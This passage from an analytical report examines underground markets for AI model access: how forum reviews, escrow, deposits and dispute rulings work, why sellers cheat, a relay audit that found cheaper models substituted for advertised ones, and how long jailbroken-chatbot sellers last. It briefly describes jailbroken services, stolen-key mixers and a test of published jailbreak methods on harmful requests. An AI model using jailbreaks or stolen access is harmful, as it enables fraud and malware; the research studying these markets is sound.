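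Sellers give free copies, usually to respected members, who test them and post reviews called vouches. *Understanding and Analyzing Appraisal Systems in the Underground Marketplaces* (Li and Liao, 2024) identified 56,229 such reviews by 18,701 people among 17 million posts from eight markets. Some are quite rigorous. The seller of Helix Crypter, a tool for hiding malware, advertised it as fully undetectable, but a reviewer ran the output through 34 antivirus products and reported that it could still be flagged as suspicious.

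Hack Forums has official reviewer groups that check applicants for scam reports, require a trial review and assign reviewers to products at random, which stops sellers from choosing their friends. But by Li and Liao's counts, these groups wrote only about a tenth of the forum's reviews of free copies. Elsewhere sellers recruit their own reviewers, and leaked messages from another forum, Nulled, show that sellers sometimes interfered with what the reviewers wrote. Even an honest review covers only one copy on one day, and the seller knows which customer is the reviewer.

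**Account age and activity.** Building up months of membership and hundreds of posts takes little extra effort for someone who planned to stay anyway, but a lot for someone who plans to cheat and leave. Holt and colleagues found that each additional post by a seller was associated with almost 4 per cent more positive comments, so 20 extra posts went with roughly twice as many. Sellers with an ordinary member's rank got about 21 times as many positive comments as the comparison group, but that group included banned and unverified accounts, and senior members had no statistically reliable advantage. A ripper can get around a forum's waiting period by taking over someone else's old account, though this was unnecessary on Carders.de, which did not enforce its waiting period.

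**Deposits.** Some forums take deposits from sellers and use them to compensate buyers those sellers cheat. *Your Word Is Your Bond*, a guide to forum etiquette from the security company Trend Micro, lists the amount a member can deposit as one factor in their rank. A deposit protects buyers only up to its amount. A seller who deposits $1,000, collects $5,000 in advance payments and disappears is still $4,000 ahead. The forum's administrators could also keep the deposit for themselves.

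**Vetting.** HackMarket.ru asked applicants for their profiles on other underground forums and proof that the profiles were theirs. Trend Micro's *Shifts in Underground Markets* reports that by 2020 there was a search engine for verifying sellers on the main dark web markets. Checking a seller's record elsewhere helps if the other forums keep good records, but a ripper who built a false reputation on one forum can bring it to the next. Some forums also test sellers' products. Since many forums have no tester or don't insist on a test, a seller can offer to have the goods tested and be fairly confident that nobody will accept.

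With **escrow**, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. It is the most direct safeguard against sellers who take the money and deliver nothing. It protects less against bad goods, because the buyer has to discover the problem before releasing the money. It is also usually optional, and a seller can advertise escrow and then find reasons to avoid it. Only about 4 per cent of the advertisements in the study by Holt and colleagues mentioned escrow, and those got no more praise than the rest. This is weak evidence about escrow itself, since the researchers could see only whether the seller offered it.

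**Dispute rulings.** On HackMarket.ru, a buyer who felt cheated filed a complaint with chat logs and proof of payment, and the accused had seven days to answer. Allodi and colleagues describe three cases:

| Amount in dispute | Length | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| $390 | 7 days | Seller banned after failing to respond |
| $2,800 | 29 days | Seller banned for lack of convincing evidence |
| $1,400 | 11 days | Seller cleared; blamed a failed internet connection |

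The sellers in the longer cases thought their reputations were worth defending, which is some evidence that reputation mattered there. But administrators base their decisions on screenshots and chat logs, which are easy to alter, and either the buyer or the seller may be lying about what happened.

The harder it is for a banned seller to return, the more effective the ban. On the chat channels, a banned seller could return by typing a new nickname. Moderators at Carders.de banned 148 accounts as duplicates, and every duplicate account that posted in the inner market did so before reaching the required 150 posts. Some of these duplicates probably belonged to people the forum had already banned. HackMarket.ru's background check made returning slow, so its bans were more effective.

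### Two years of contracts on Hack Forums

All of these studies had to infer trades from what people said about them. *Turning Up the Dial*, by Vu, Hughes and colleagues, used more direct records from the contract system on Hack Forums. The forum introduced this system in June 2018, after widespread complaints about scams. One member proposes a contract, the other accepts it, and both can mark it complete and rate each other. Either can open a dispute, which makes the contract's details public. The forum offered no official escrow service, so the system recorded deals without protecting the money. In March 2019 the forum made contracts compulsory and threatened to close the accounts of anyone who avoided them.

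The researchers collected 188,236 contracts over two years. Members completed 43 per cent of them and disputed about 1 per cent, or roughly one dispute for every 39 completed contracts. The forum has a history of scams, and the dispute rate may understate them, because another 40 per cent of contracts ended up as "incomplete". Some of these were presumably cases where someone changed their mind, and others may have been scams that the victim didn't think worth reporting. Members completed only 33 per cent of ordinary sales, compared with 70 per cent of exchanges, which were mostly swaps of one currency for another.

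Many newcomers also got started by swapping currencies. People are reluctant to trade with someone who has no record, but newcomers can only build a record by trading. A small swap of PayPal money for bitcoin risks little and leaves a public record of a completed trade. Most of the new members who went on to trade heavily built their reputations this way, while a minority did so by selling products. Traders were also more forgiving of established users. In the year after contracts became compulsory, first-time users with negative ratings completed fewer contracts, while established users with negative ratings completed more.

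The trade was very concentrated. About 5 per cent of users took part in more than 70 per cent of the contracts, and almost half of the people who proposed contracts proposed only one. Vu and colleagues think the public record helped the big traders most, because they had built reputations before the small customers arrived. Herley and Florêncio would expect roughly this of people trying to avoid the ripper tax, except that here it happened in an open forum instead of in private gangs.

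Members can manipulate this record too. Around 88 per cent of the contracts were private, so outsiders could see who traded but not what they traded. When the researchers checked 163 public contracts worth more than $1,000, they confirmed the stated value of only half and found that the real value of another 43 per cent was different, usually lower. Two accomplices can also record a trade that never happened and attach a stranger's real bitcoin payment as proof.

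In early 2020 the forum introduced a separate contract type for free copies given in exchange for vouches, and by June the number of these contracts completed each month had more than doubled. Sellers would probably not give products away unless a good reputation was worth something to them.

### When honesty pays

A good name is worth the profit it will bring in later, and a seller can compare that with the profit from cheating today. Suppose a seller earns *p* in each period of honest trade. In any period, the seller could instead cheat everyone, take *D* and lose the name for good. The business survives from each period to the next with probability *s*. The seller certainly earns *p* now, earns it again next period with probability *s*, again in the period after that with probability *s*², and so on:

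p + sp + s²p + … = p / (1 − s)

Honesty pays if this is at least as much as the seller would get by cheating:

p / (1 − s) ≥ D

If *p* is $40 and *D* is $100, then 1 − *s* can be at most 0.4. The chance of surviving each period must therefore be at least 0.6, so the seller has to expect at least two and a half periods of business, including the current one.

| Chance of surviving each period | Expected periods in business | Expected profit from honesty | Profit from cheating now |
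|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | $80 | $100 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.8 | 5 | $200 | $100 |
| 0.9 | 10 | $400 | $100 |

Most of the devices change one of these numbers. Good ratings bring in customers and raise *p*. Escrow lowers *D* because the seller can't take money that someone else is holding. A deposit also lowers *D*. If the seller forfeits $30 by cheating, *D* falls to $70, and a survival chance of about 0.43 is enough. Anything that shortens a seller's expected career, including police pressure, lowers *s* and makes cheating more attractive. Impatience has the same effect, because a seller who badly needs money this week cares little about next month's profit.

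The formula assumes that a seller who cheats can never start again, which is often false. Suppose a cheat can immediately buy a new account as good as the old one. Cheating brings in $60 more than an honest period does, so it pays whenever the new account costs less than $60, however long the seller expects to stay in business. An established account is harder to replace if newcomers have to wait for customers. At a survival chance of 0.9, two periods without sales would cost the seller about $68 in expected profit, which is enough to deter cheating. At 0.6, they would cost only about $38, which is too little to deter it.

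It also assumes that the chance of surviving stays the same. For a seller who has decided to retire, that chance is zero, and the comparison is just $40 against $100. This is the logic of an exit scam, in which a seller or a market keeps taking orders, keeps the money and disappears. More customers pay in advance when they trust a seller, so *D* is likely to be highest for the sellers who look safest.

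Markets that hold escrow face the same temptation on a larger scale. Suppose a market charges 5 per cent commission and holds each payment for ten days. It always holds ten days' worth of sales, which equals 200 days of commission, so honesty pays only if its administrators expect to stay in business for at least another 200 days. Evolution, a dark web market that shut down in March 2015, is the best-known example of a market closed by its own administrators. With escrow, buyers therefore have to trust one large intermediary instead of many small sellers, and although that intermediary has more to lose by cheating, it can also steal much more.

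Sellers can also serve their regular customers well and cheat only the occasional newcomer, whose complaint carries less weight. If buyers detect only some of the cheating, a seller can often take the $100 and keep the name. At a survival chance of 0.8, honesty pays only if buyers catch at least 37.5 per cent of the cheating. Someone who buys a stolen card quickly finds out whether it works, but a buyer of model access may never realise that the answers come from a cheaper model. If buyers never notice, cheating pays however long the seller expects to stay in business.

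## Whether buyers can tell what model access they have bought

Someone who pays $60 for a month of Claude finds out within minutes whether the login works. It takes much longer to tell whether the answers really come from Claude, and many buyers never find out. Buyers also can't know at the start whether the access will last the full month.

Ratings and escrow work best against sellers who deliver nothing, because those customers know they have been cheated. A customer who hasn't noticed that the seller substituted a cheaper model will leave an honest good review. Reviews also tend to come early, and one written after a single evening with a stolen account is no evidence that the account will still work a few days later.

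Escrow suits a single delivery, such as a file or a batch of passwords, because the buyer can check the goods and then release the money. With a month of service, there is no good time to release it. If the escrow agent pays the seller on day one, the buyer has no protection for the other 29 days. If the agent waits until day 30, the seller has to fund a month of computing, and the buyer can use all of it and then complain. Small payments solve most of this problem without an agent, because someone who tops up a relay balance $5 at a time can't lose much more than $5 if the relay disappears.

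An agent would also struggle to judge a complaint that the seller had supplied the wrong model. The same model can word its answers differently each time, and asking its name doesn't help because the seller's hidden instructions can make it give any name.

### When nothing arrives

Lin and colleagues received seven of the ten services they paid for. With so few purchases, the true rate of non-delivery could have been anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The three services they did not receive were WormGPT and FraudGPT, the best-known names in the market, and BLACKHATGPT, which had the highest monthly price. Sellers of famous or expensive services can collect more in advance payments before word of non-delivery spreads, so these are roughly the services where one would expect cheating. But WormGPT's seller closed the business that August and may have stopped serving new customers without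 ever planning to cheat them.

The evidence from 2026 is less precise. Hughes and colleagues saw more sellers on crime forums pretending to resell Claude, and Izvestia's *Код вне доступа* (2026) reports that Russians are overpaying swindlers for Claude accounts that may not let them use the model at all. Neither source gives a rate of fraud, and complaints would also rise if the trade grew without fraud becoming more common.

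One case suggests that reputation can help buyers. The man who offered Okta a $40 video account had been banned from BreachForums, and a buyer who looked him up could have learned of the ban and avoided him. But he was still finding people to sell to.

### The relay audit

The best evidence on whether buyers get the right model comes from the relay audit by Zhang and colleagues. They tested three of the 17 relays they had found through academic code, between September and December 2025. They chose relays that were popular with researchers, were open to the public and sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They call these A, E and H. Individuals run A and E, and a registered company runs H. Relay E buys from more than 54 suppliers and openly labels some of its options as degraded or distilled, so Zhang and colleagues used only those it labelled official.

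They tested eight models at each of three relays, for 24 combinations in all. They identified each model with LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds which of 60 known models gives the closest answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, or 46 per cent, the closest match was not the model on sale. In another three, the match was the advertised model, but the relay's answers were more than 1.25 times as far from the reference answers as the official model's were. Five of the 11 mismatches were at relay A, four at H and two at E.

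The researchers also tested the method on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three with a swapped model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of the swaps. At a 3 per cent rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average, so most of the 11 failures probably reflect real differences in what the relays served, though not all of them look like cheating.

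| Model on sale | Closest match | Relay | Cost of the match to the relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E | Much lower |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H | Lower |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H | Lower |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H | Same per token, but fewer tokens |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older DeepSeek V3 | A | Similar |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A | Higher |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H | Higher |
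| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E | Higher |

In four of the 11 mismatches, the model identified was more expensive than the one advertised, a substitution that wouldn't make the seller money. The relay may have redirected an old model's name to a newer version, or LLMmap may have confused two closely related models. Relay A advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash but appeared to serve Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs three times as much for input and six times as much for output on Zhang and colleagues' own price list. They nevertheless describe this as a cheaper model sold at a premium. Relay A did overcharge, at about seven times the official price of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

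LLMmap's most surprising match, of GPT-5 with a small open-weight model called GLM-4-9B, is probably wrong. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the supposed GPT-5 at relays A and E scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one, which solves most of the problems. A model as small as GLM-4-9B could not do that. Qwen2.5-7B, which is of similar size, scored 3 per cent when the researchers tested it directly. LLMmap always returns one of its 60 models, and in both cases even the closest was a poor fit. The relays were serving a strong model, though it may not have been GPT-5.

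The case against relay H's GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because its fingerprint closely matched a cheaper model and its AIME score also fell sharply. The same is true of DeepSeek-Reasoner at relays A and H. Relay A's version scored 39 points below the official one on AIME, about the gap one would expect if the relay had turned off the reasoning that people buy this model for.

A second test statistically compared the relays' answers with official ones, without trying to identify the model. It found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. On the researchers' own services, the test raised few false alarms but missed 19 per cent of the model swaps, so passing it is weak evidence that a relay provides the model it advertises.

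### The right model with worse answers

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three relays. Yet its accuracy on MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions, fell from 84 per cent through Google to about 37 per cent through each relay. Its accuracy on a test of legal reasoning fell by 40 to 43 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays were serving the real model with its reasoning disabled or cut back to save money.

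The three relays' MedQA scores were within about a percentage point of each other. Three sellers cheating independently would be unlikely to get such similar scores, so a shared supplier or technical setting seems a better explanation. Either way, the customer got a much worse product, and checking the model's name would not have revealed this.

Price did not predict quality in the audit. Relay H charged 9 per cent more than the official price for OpenAI and Google models, while E charged about 28 per cent less. But E scored on average only 2.6 points below the official models on the science and mathematics tests, compared with 6.5 for H and 9.8 for A. Zhang and colleagues found no statistical relation between price and lost accuracy, and say this refutes the idea that more expensive relays are more faithful. However, 24 cases from three sellers are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

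A customer is unlikely to notice some of these swaps in ordinary use. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the official GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9. A buyer would have to ask each model about 14,000 such questions to detect a gap that small reliably. On AIME the scores were 14.4 and 3.3 per cent, so around a hundred problems of that difficulty would be enough. Someone who wants phishing emails will probably never ask anything hard enough to tell the two models apart, and may not lose much from the swap.

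The audit's results have already spread in exaggerated form. The security company SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* states that swaps happen in nearly half of all calls across the 17 relays. The figure covers only 24 combinations at three relays, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly decline to extend it to the other 14.

### How much of this applies to criminal buyers

The audited relays served researchers and developers, and mostly charged between about 60 and 110 per cent of the official price. Many relays in 2026 charge 2 to 15 per cent of the official price. A relay that pays for its tokens and sells them that cheaply has a much stronger reason to substitute a weaker model, so the audit may understate how common substitution is among the cheapest relays.

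Stolen access changes a seller's incentive to substitute cheaper models. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) describes Google's research on "LLM mixers", relays that pool stolen keys. Google linked one, apparently Jet Night, to someone who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Because the victim pays, the best model costs the seller no more than the worst, and the seller's only reason to economise is to make the key last longer. A seller using stolen keys could therefore be more likely to supply the advertised model than one who pays for access, though nobody seems to have tested this.

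The model's name matters less for a wrapper. WormGPT 4's developers won't say which model they use, so they have made no claim about it that could be false. Their customers are paying for answers that other services refuse to give, and can use a free trial to check in five minutes whether they get them. It is harder for buyers to judge whether the answers are any good, especially if they chose the service because they can't write malware themselves.

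A buyer's own jailbreak may also work less well through a relay than on the official model. Zhang and colleagues tried four published jailbreak methods on a standard set of 100 harmful requests and had another model score the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. With one method, answers from the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while those from the relays' versions scored only 0.67 or 0.68. This gap would cause measurement errors in safety research, but a criminal would probably blame the jailbreak or assume that Google had patched it.

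### Trials, vouch copies and testing sites

A malware seller can't change a reviewer's free copy of a program after sending it, but the operator of a relay or wrapper can choose which model to use for each request. The operator can give reviewers and trial users the real model, then switch them to a cheaper one once they have paid, or only at busy times. Free trials and vouch copies are therefore better evidence of what buyers will get from a program than from a hosted service.

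Payment after use protects the buyer better. The credit broker who offered Lenhard these terms took on the risk of non-delivery, which he could bear because he could cut off a customer who didn't pay. But the customer would still have to notice a swapped model before paying.

Some relays now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, and testing sites now check relays for buyers. One site, TokenAPI Scan, runs 11 checks on relays selling Claude and seven each on those selling OpenAI's and Google's models. Its strongest check uses a cryptographic signature that Anthropic attaches to Claude's reasoning, which a relay can't forge without Anthropic's key. A valid signature proves that Claude handled that one request, but the relay could still recognise the test and send ordinary customers' requests to another model.

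The site also looks for relays that overstate how many tokens they used. In its example, a relay charges for 3,200 tokens when the model produced 1,800, so the customer gets the right model and still pays 78 per cent too much.

A relay needs at least three tests to appear on the main ranking. If it swaps the model in a random 10 per cent of requests and a test always detects a swap, it has about a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of passing all three. A 90 per cent chance of catching it would require 22 tests. The site gives relays with few tests a low confidence label, which helps buyers who read it.

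TokenAPI Scan says that it runs no relay and takes no money from the companies it tests. This is hard to check because its operators are anonymous and its testing software is closed. Buyers who don't trust a relay have to decide whether to trust the tester, much as buyers who use escrow have to trust the agent.

### What a replacement guarantee costs

Some sellers promise "guaranteed access", an offer that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, described to the Financial Times in September 2026. If the provider bans the first account, the seller supplies new credentials at no extra charge, according to 凤凰网's summary of the interview, *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026).

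Such a promise is valuable because accounts often stop working. Ведомости's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) describes middlemen constantly looking for replacements for blocked Claude accounts. InternetUA's *Через крадіжку сесій. Anthropic почала примусово виходити з акаунтів користувачів Claude* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic also forcibly logged out sessions that criminals had stolen with malware. If the malware is still on the victim's computer, it can steal the next session, so a seller could "replace" a dead login with a new login to the same account.

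The cost of a guarantee depends on how often accounts fail and what a new one costs. Suppose a seller charges $60 a month and gives each customer one account. Every account has the same chance *q* of a ban each day, and the seller replaces it immediately. Over 30 days the customer needs an average of 1 + 30*q* accounts. If each costs the seller *c*, then:

Profit per customer = 60 − *c*(1 + 30*q*)

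| Cost of each account | 2% banned per day | 5% banned per day | 10% banned per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | +$52 | +$47.50 | +$40 |
| $20 | +$28 | +$10 | −$20 |
| $40 | −$4 | −$40 | −$100 |

All of these figures are assumptions, since reliable ban rates are not public. If accounts cost the seller $20 each and have a 5 per cent daily ban rate, the seller can expect to supply 1.5 replacements over a 30-day subscription. The guarantee then costs the seller $30, half the $60 subscription price. If accounts cost $5 each, it costs $7.50.

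Identity checks push sellers towards the bottom row. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Chinese account sellers now use synthetic documents as well as recruiting real people. If this raised the cost of an account from $20 to $40, a seller losing 5 per cent of accounts a day would have to charge $100 to break even. Tredger gives $100 to $250 as the price of a comparable legitimate plan, so customers who only wanted a discount would have little reason to stay.

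A guarantee to replace banned accounts can be a sign of quality, because it costs less to a seller whose accounts last. At $20 an account, the expected replacements over 30 days cost $12 for each account sold if 2 per cent are banned each day, and $60 if 10 per cent are. A seller with bad accounts can't afford to honour the guarantee for long. But a ripper (a seller who sets out to cheat buyers) can offer the same guarantee at no cost, because they never intend to honour it.

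Bans may also come in waves. If a provider finds a pattern that identifies half of a seller's 1,000 accounts, the seller owes 500 replacements, or $10,000 worth at $20 each. The seller may also have lost its source of new accounts, since those would probably match the same pattern. The seller is then most tempted to disappear with customers' money, just when they most need the guarantee. Mixers handle a single ban more smoothly because their software sends the next request through another key, and the customer may not notice. But they have the same problem if most of their keys stop working.

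### Warranties on stolen cards and accounts

Sellers of stolen card numbers have long offered refunds or replacements for cards that don't work, but the buyer usually has to check the card and complain soon after the sale. The warranty covers the card's condition at sale, which both sides can establish with a test payment. It can't cover much more, because a buyer could empty the card, wait for the bank to block it and then claim that it never worked.

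Guaranteed model access covers what happens after the sale, so it resembles the replacement offers on hijacked streaming accounts, where the seller supplies another login if the owner changes the password. However, the buyer of a streaming account can see that the films play, and watching them doesn't make the account much more likely to fail, whereas an AI customer's requests can get the account banned. A flat-price guarantee is most attractive to the people who send the riskiest requests, and they cost the seller the most. The seller could refuse to cover bans that the customer caused, but providers may not explain a ban in enough detail to show who was responsible.

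### Does reputation work here?

None of the main studies of this trade has measured whether well-reviewed sellers of AI access deliver more reliably than unknown ones. Lin and colleagues recorded what sellers delivered, and Zhang and colleagues tested what the relays served, but neither group compared the results with sellers' reputations. The best available judgement is therefore based on what customers can observe.

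Reputation probably helps buyers avoid sellers who deliver nothing, as it does in the older markets. It should also help them judge replacement guarantees, which are easier to review than the accounts themselves because a customer whose account dies can report whether the seller replaced it. A year of honoured claims shows that a seller replaces dead accounts, which vouches posted on the day of purchase can't show. Escrow adds little in either case, because a subscription has no natural point at which to release the money.

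A seller's reputation is probably almost useless at present for judging which model the seller provides. In the worked example of when honesty is profitable, a seller with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each period stayed honest only if buyers caught at least 37.5 per cent of the cheating. The real detection rate is likely to be far lower, because few customers run hard mathematics problems or fingerprinting software on a service they bought to save money. Testing sites could raise the detection rate for relays that sell openly, but they can do less for a seller on Telegram who gives each customer a private address.

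Researchers could replace some of this guesswork fairly cheaply with test purchases. If half of unknown sellers cheat and a quarter of well-reviewed ones do, about 58 purchases from each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At $60 each, the purchases would cost roughly $7,000, though permission to pay more than a hundred criminals might be harder to get than the money.

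## How long sellers last and what closes them

Suppose someone joins a crime forum in January and starts selling a jailbroken chatbot in March. The first stolen key stops working after four days and the first jailbreak after a week, but the seller replaces both and customers hardly notice. In June the web host shuts down the site, and the seller opens another under the same name. The seller quits in August, but the advertisement stays online. In October a stranger starts selling a different chatbot under the old name.

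In this example, the key lasted four days, the jailbreak a week, the first storefront three months and the service five months. The brand is still in use, as is WormGPT's after more than three years. Someone who checked only the advertisement in December would count the business as still operating.

Reputation belongs to the seller's identity, so it can build up only while the same person keeps trading under a name that buyers recognise. That period is the hardest of these lifetimes to measure, because sellers change names and other people copy them.

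### Sellers on the dark web

The best measurements come from markets that mostly sold drugs. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, copied the pages of 35 dark web markets a total of 1,908 times, mostly between 2013 and 2015, and analysed 16 in detail. They estimated sales from listed prices and the feedback buyers left on their purchases.

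The researchers found 29,258 aliases, each a name on one market. They treated two aliases as the same seller if the names differed only in capitalization, if a dark web search engine linked them, or if they used the same encryption key. That left 9,386 sellers, with an average of about three aliases each. "Sally" and "Sally!" would count as two sellers unless the search engine or a shared key linked them, so real careers were probably somewhat longer than measured.

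Half of the aliases were gone within 172 days and half of the sellers within 220. But about a quarter of the sellers stayed for years, under various names on various markets. About 70 per cent of sellers never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods, while the top 1 per cent, roughly 94 people, made 51.5 per cent of all sales by value. Many of those who left early probably never built much of a business.

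In *Plug and Prey?*, Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) studied the other things these markets sold to find out which criminal services had become commodities, meaning that a buyer could get much the same result from any seller. They combined the earlier data with new copies of AlphaBay, a market that police closed in 2017, and trained software on hand-labelled examples to sort 44,060 listings from eight markets.

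Between 2011 and 2017, criminals spent $8.5 million on supplies for their own schemes, 93 per cent of it on cash-out goods, chiefly stolen card details. They spent about $610,000 on all other supplies, including malware, hijacked computers, spam lists and hosting. Retail customers spent almost as much, about $600,000, on small batches of accounts for services such as Netflix and Spotify. Stolen access was therefore already selling almost as well as malware and these other supplies before anyone sold AI.

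The listings themselves were short-lived:

| What the listing offered | Median life of the listing |
|---|---|
| Malware for controlling a victim's computer remotely | 44 days |
| Other malware | 30 days |
| Stolen cards and other cash-out goods | 22 days |
| Networks of hijacked computers | 18 days |
| Code that exploits a software flaw | 11 days |
| Hosting | 10 days |

A stolen card usually becomes worthless soon after the first buyer uses it, so 22 days is longer than expected. Van Wegberg and colleagues suggest that sellers may have restocked the same listing or kept selling cards that no longer worked, or that card companies may have been slow to notice the fraud. Listings for AI accounts can outlast the accounts in the same ways.

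Van Wegberg and colleagues also point out that these markets suit one-off purchases but are poorly suited to subscriptions. Their figures are therefore a better guide to the trade in stolen AI accounts than to the trade in chatbots sold by monthly subscription, whose sellers mostly use Telegram or their own websites.

### What became of the services from 2023

The only comparable follow-up of AI services covered just nine. Lin and colleagues obtained them in 2023 and checked them in March 2024, when most were between seven and eleven months old. Four were still available.

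| Service | March 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT, MakerGPT | Available | The product was a jailbreak prompt |
| XXXGPT | Available | Ran on the chatbot site Poe |
| FreedomGPT | Available | Ran on an uncensored open-weight model |
| WolfGPT, Evil-GPT, DarkGPT | Not working | OpenAI retired the models on 4 January 2024 |
| BadGPT, EscapeGPT | Not working | The websites shut down |

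Four out of nine is 44 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 73 per cent. That range is too narrow because the calculation assumes that the services' outcomes were independent, but three of them ended when OpenAI withdrew old models from all its customers. OpenAI may not have known those three services existed.

The four survivors also make the market look more durable than it was, because two of them, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were pieces of text. Buyers keep the text if the seller disappears, although it is useful only while a model responds to it. Excluding those two, two of seven services survived.

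The loss of a website doesn't explain why a service ended. EscapeGPT's seller announced its closure without giving a reason. BadGPT's site may have gone offline because the host dropped it or because the seller stopped paying for it.

Advertisements lasted much better than the services. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, though one seller had posted 11 of them on two markets, so the 25 are not independent cases. Lin and colleagues mention continuing good reviews for four services, including the three that stopped working in January, but they don't date the reviews, which may be older than the closures. In June 2024, WormGPT's storefront was still online, ten months after its seller announced the end of the project. BLACKHATGPT's storefront was also still online, and that service had taken the researchers' money and given them nothing. A storefront costs little to keep online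 and might still bring in a payment.

Only FraudGPT's listing had disappeared. Yet Rapid7 describes FraudGPT as long-lived on the black market and a staple of the underground economy in 2026. It also reports that the product has changed from a standalone model into a wrapper around jailbroken commercial ones. Rapid7 may be describing one persistent business or several unrelated ones, and the name alone isn't enough to tell which.

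Free chatbots survived at a higher rate than the paid services. Of the 198 that Lin and colleagues found on Poe and FlowGPT, 150 (76 per cent) were still available in March 2024, several months after the researchers reported them to the sites. Their creators had no customers to support, and the sites provided the hosting. But a page can stay up after its jailbreak has stopped working, so the true survival rate may be lower.

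Nobody has tracked the people who sell AI services the way Soska and Christin tracked dark web sellers. The limited evidence suggests that many AI sellers start with little reputation to lose. WormGPT's seller had a Hack Forums account from January 2021, but most other sellers had registered after February 2023 and did little except promote their AI products.

Buyers don't always seem to mind when a seller is new. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two sellers in 2026, CyberThreat and VOLTIC, who offered cheap access to mainstream models. Both were new to the underground markets, but their posts soon attracted interest and endorsements. Access to Claude is close to a commodity, so buyers may care less about who sells it as long as it works. The endorsements could also have come from friends or from the sellers' other accounts. A third seller, ApexDev, already had good feedback for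 building websites and control panels before launching an AI tool for making malware in April. Forum members had brought complaints against ApexDev, who seems to have settled them all and kept trading.

### Several causes of closure at once

Soska and Christin list 35 markets, 27 of which had closed. They suspected that the owners of 14 had run off with customers' money. Police seized seven, and the owners of the other six closed them voluntarily. Police therefore caused about a quarter of the closures, and 20 of the 28 markets they did not seize also closed.

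Sellers of AI access face all of these risks and also depend on a provider that can cut off the model. Imagine that fraud, arrest and loss of interest together close sellers at a rate of 0.05 a month, which means that about 5 per cent of those still open close each month. Provider action closes them at a rate of 0.10. If the two causes are independent, the rates add up, and the share of sellers still open after *t* months is:

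e^(−(0.05 + 0.10) × *t*)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. After six months the exponent is −0.9, so 41 per cent of the sellers are left. Without the provider, the exponent would be −0.3 and 74 per cent would be left. Half of the sellers would be gone in less than five months with both causes, compared with about 14 months with the first cause alone.

A shorter expected career also makes cheating more tempting. By the formula for when honesty pays, a seller who faces only the first cause can expect about 20 months of profit from honest trade. Adding the risk from the provider reduces that to about seven months. An exit scam that brought in a year's profit would earn less than honest trade in the first case and more in the second.

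Assuming that sellers leave at a constant rate is a simplification. If half of the remaining dark web sellers had left every 220 days, only 10 per cent would have been there after two years, but about a quarter stayed for years. Newcomers evidently leave quickly, while a core of established sellers hardly leaves. Buyers therefore have a reason to consider how long a seller has been active, at least where the seller controls the supply of goods. This is less useful for wrappers, because a two-year-old wrapper can lose access to its model as suddenly as a new one.

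The assumption that sellers close independently is worse, because many may rely on the same provider. With the same two rates as before, a provider might find and close ten sellers one at a time in one market, but close all ten with a single decision in another.

| After six months | Provider closes sellers separately | One decision closes them all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share still open | 41% | 41% |
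| Chance that at least one is open | 99.5% | 55% |
| Chance that none is open | 0.5% | 45% |

The expected share is the same in both markets, but a customer in the first can almost certainly find another seller, while there is a 45 per cent chance that the second has no sellers left. Observers could easily misjudge how durable the second market is. There is a 55 per cent chance that the provider does nothing for six months, in which case the sellers look nearly as durable as they would without a provider. If the provider does act, the whole trade looks extremely fragile.

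Providers' actual decisions fall between these two cases. When a provider cancels one stolen key, sellers who use other keys are unaffected. Retiring a model or blocking a widely used jailbreak disrupts every seller who relied on it on the same day, though some will recover by switching to another model. In 2026 ThreatDown traced some of the most active malicious AI tools and found that they still run on models rented from mainstream providers. But in July it also counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that their publishers said had no guardrails. No provider can shut down a seller who hosts one of these models, though customers can download the same models for free.

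Dark web sellers also lost their storefronts in groups, because a market's closure took down every storefront on it. But they kept their goods, and many had an alias on another market where they could sell them. A wrapper seller who loses access to the model keeps the shop and the customers but has nothing to sell.

### What forum members want

Sellers also close when too few people want the product. Hughes and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on demand, and their method affects how reliable each finding is.

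The researchers found their 97,895 threads by searching the CrimeBB archive for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". One matching post brought in the whole thread, so many of the threads have little to do with AI. The researchers read about 3,200 of them closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 from across the topics their sorting software had found, and 2,603 that a locally run language model had flagged as being about programming with AI. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

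About 80 per cent of the flagged threads were relevant, but the model almost always got the finer categories wrong. Hughes and colleagues say that the flagged threads alone would have been "wholly misleading", because they made AI programming look far more common than it was. The random samples corrected for this.

That correction is much weaker in the update. The archive sample now runs to 10 July 2026 and contains 175,290 threads, but the language model had flagged 548 of the 575 threads that the researchers read. The update is therefore good evidence of what forum members who program with AI talk about, but it doesn't reliably show how many of them there are.

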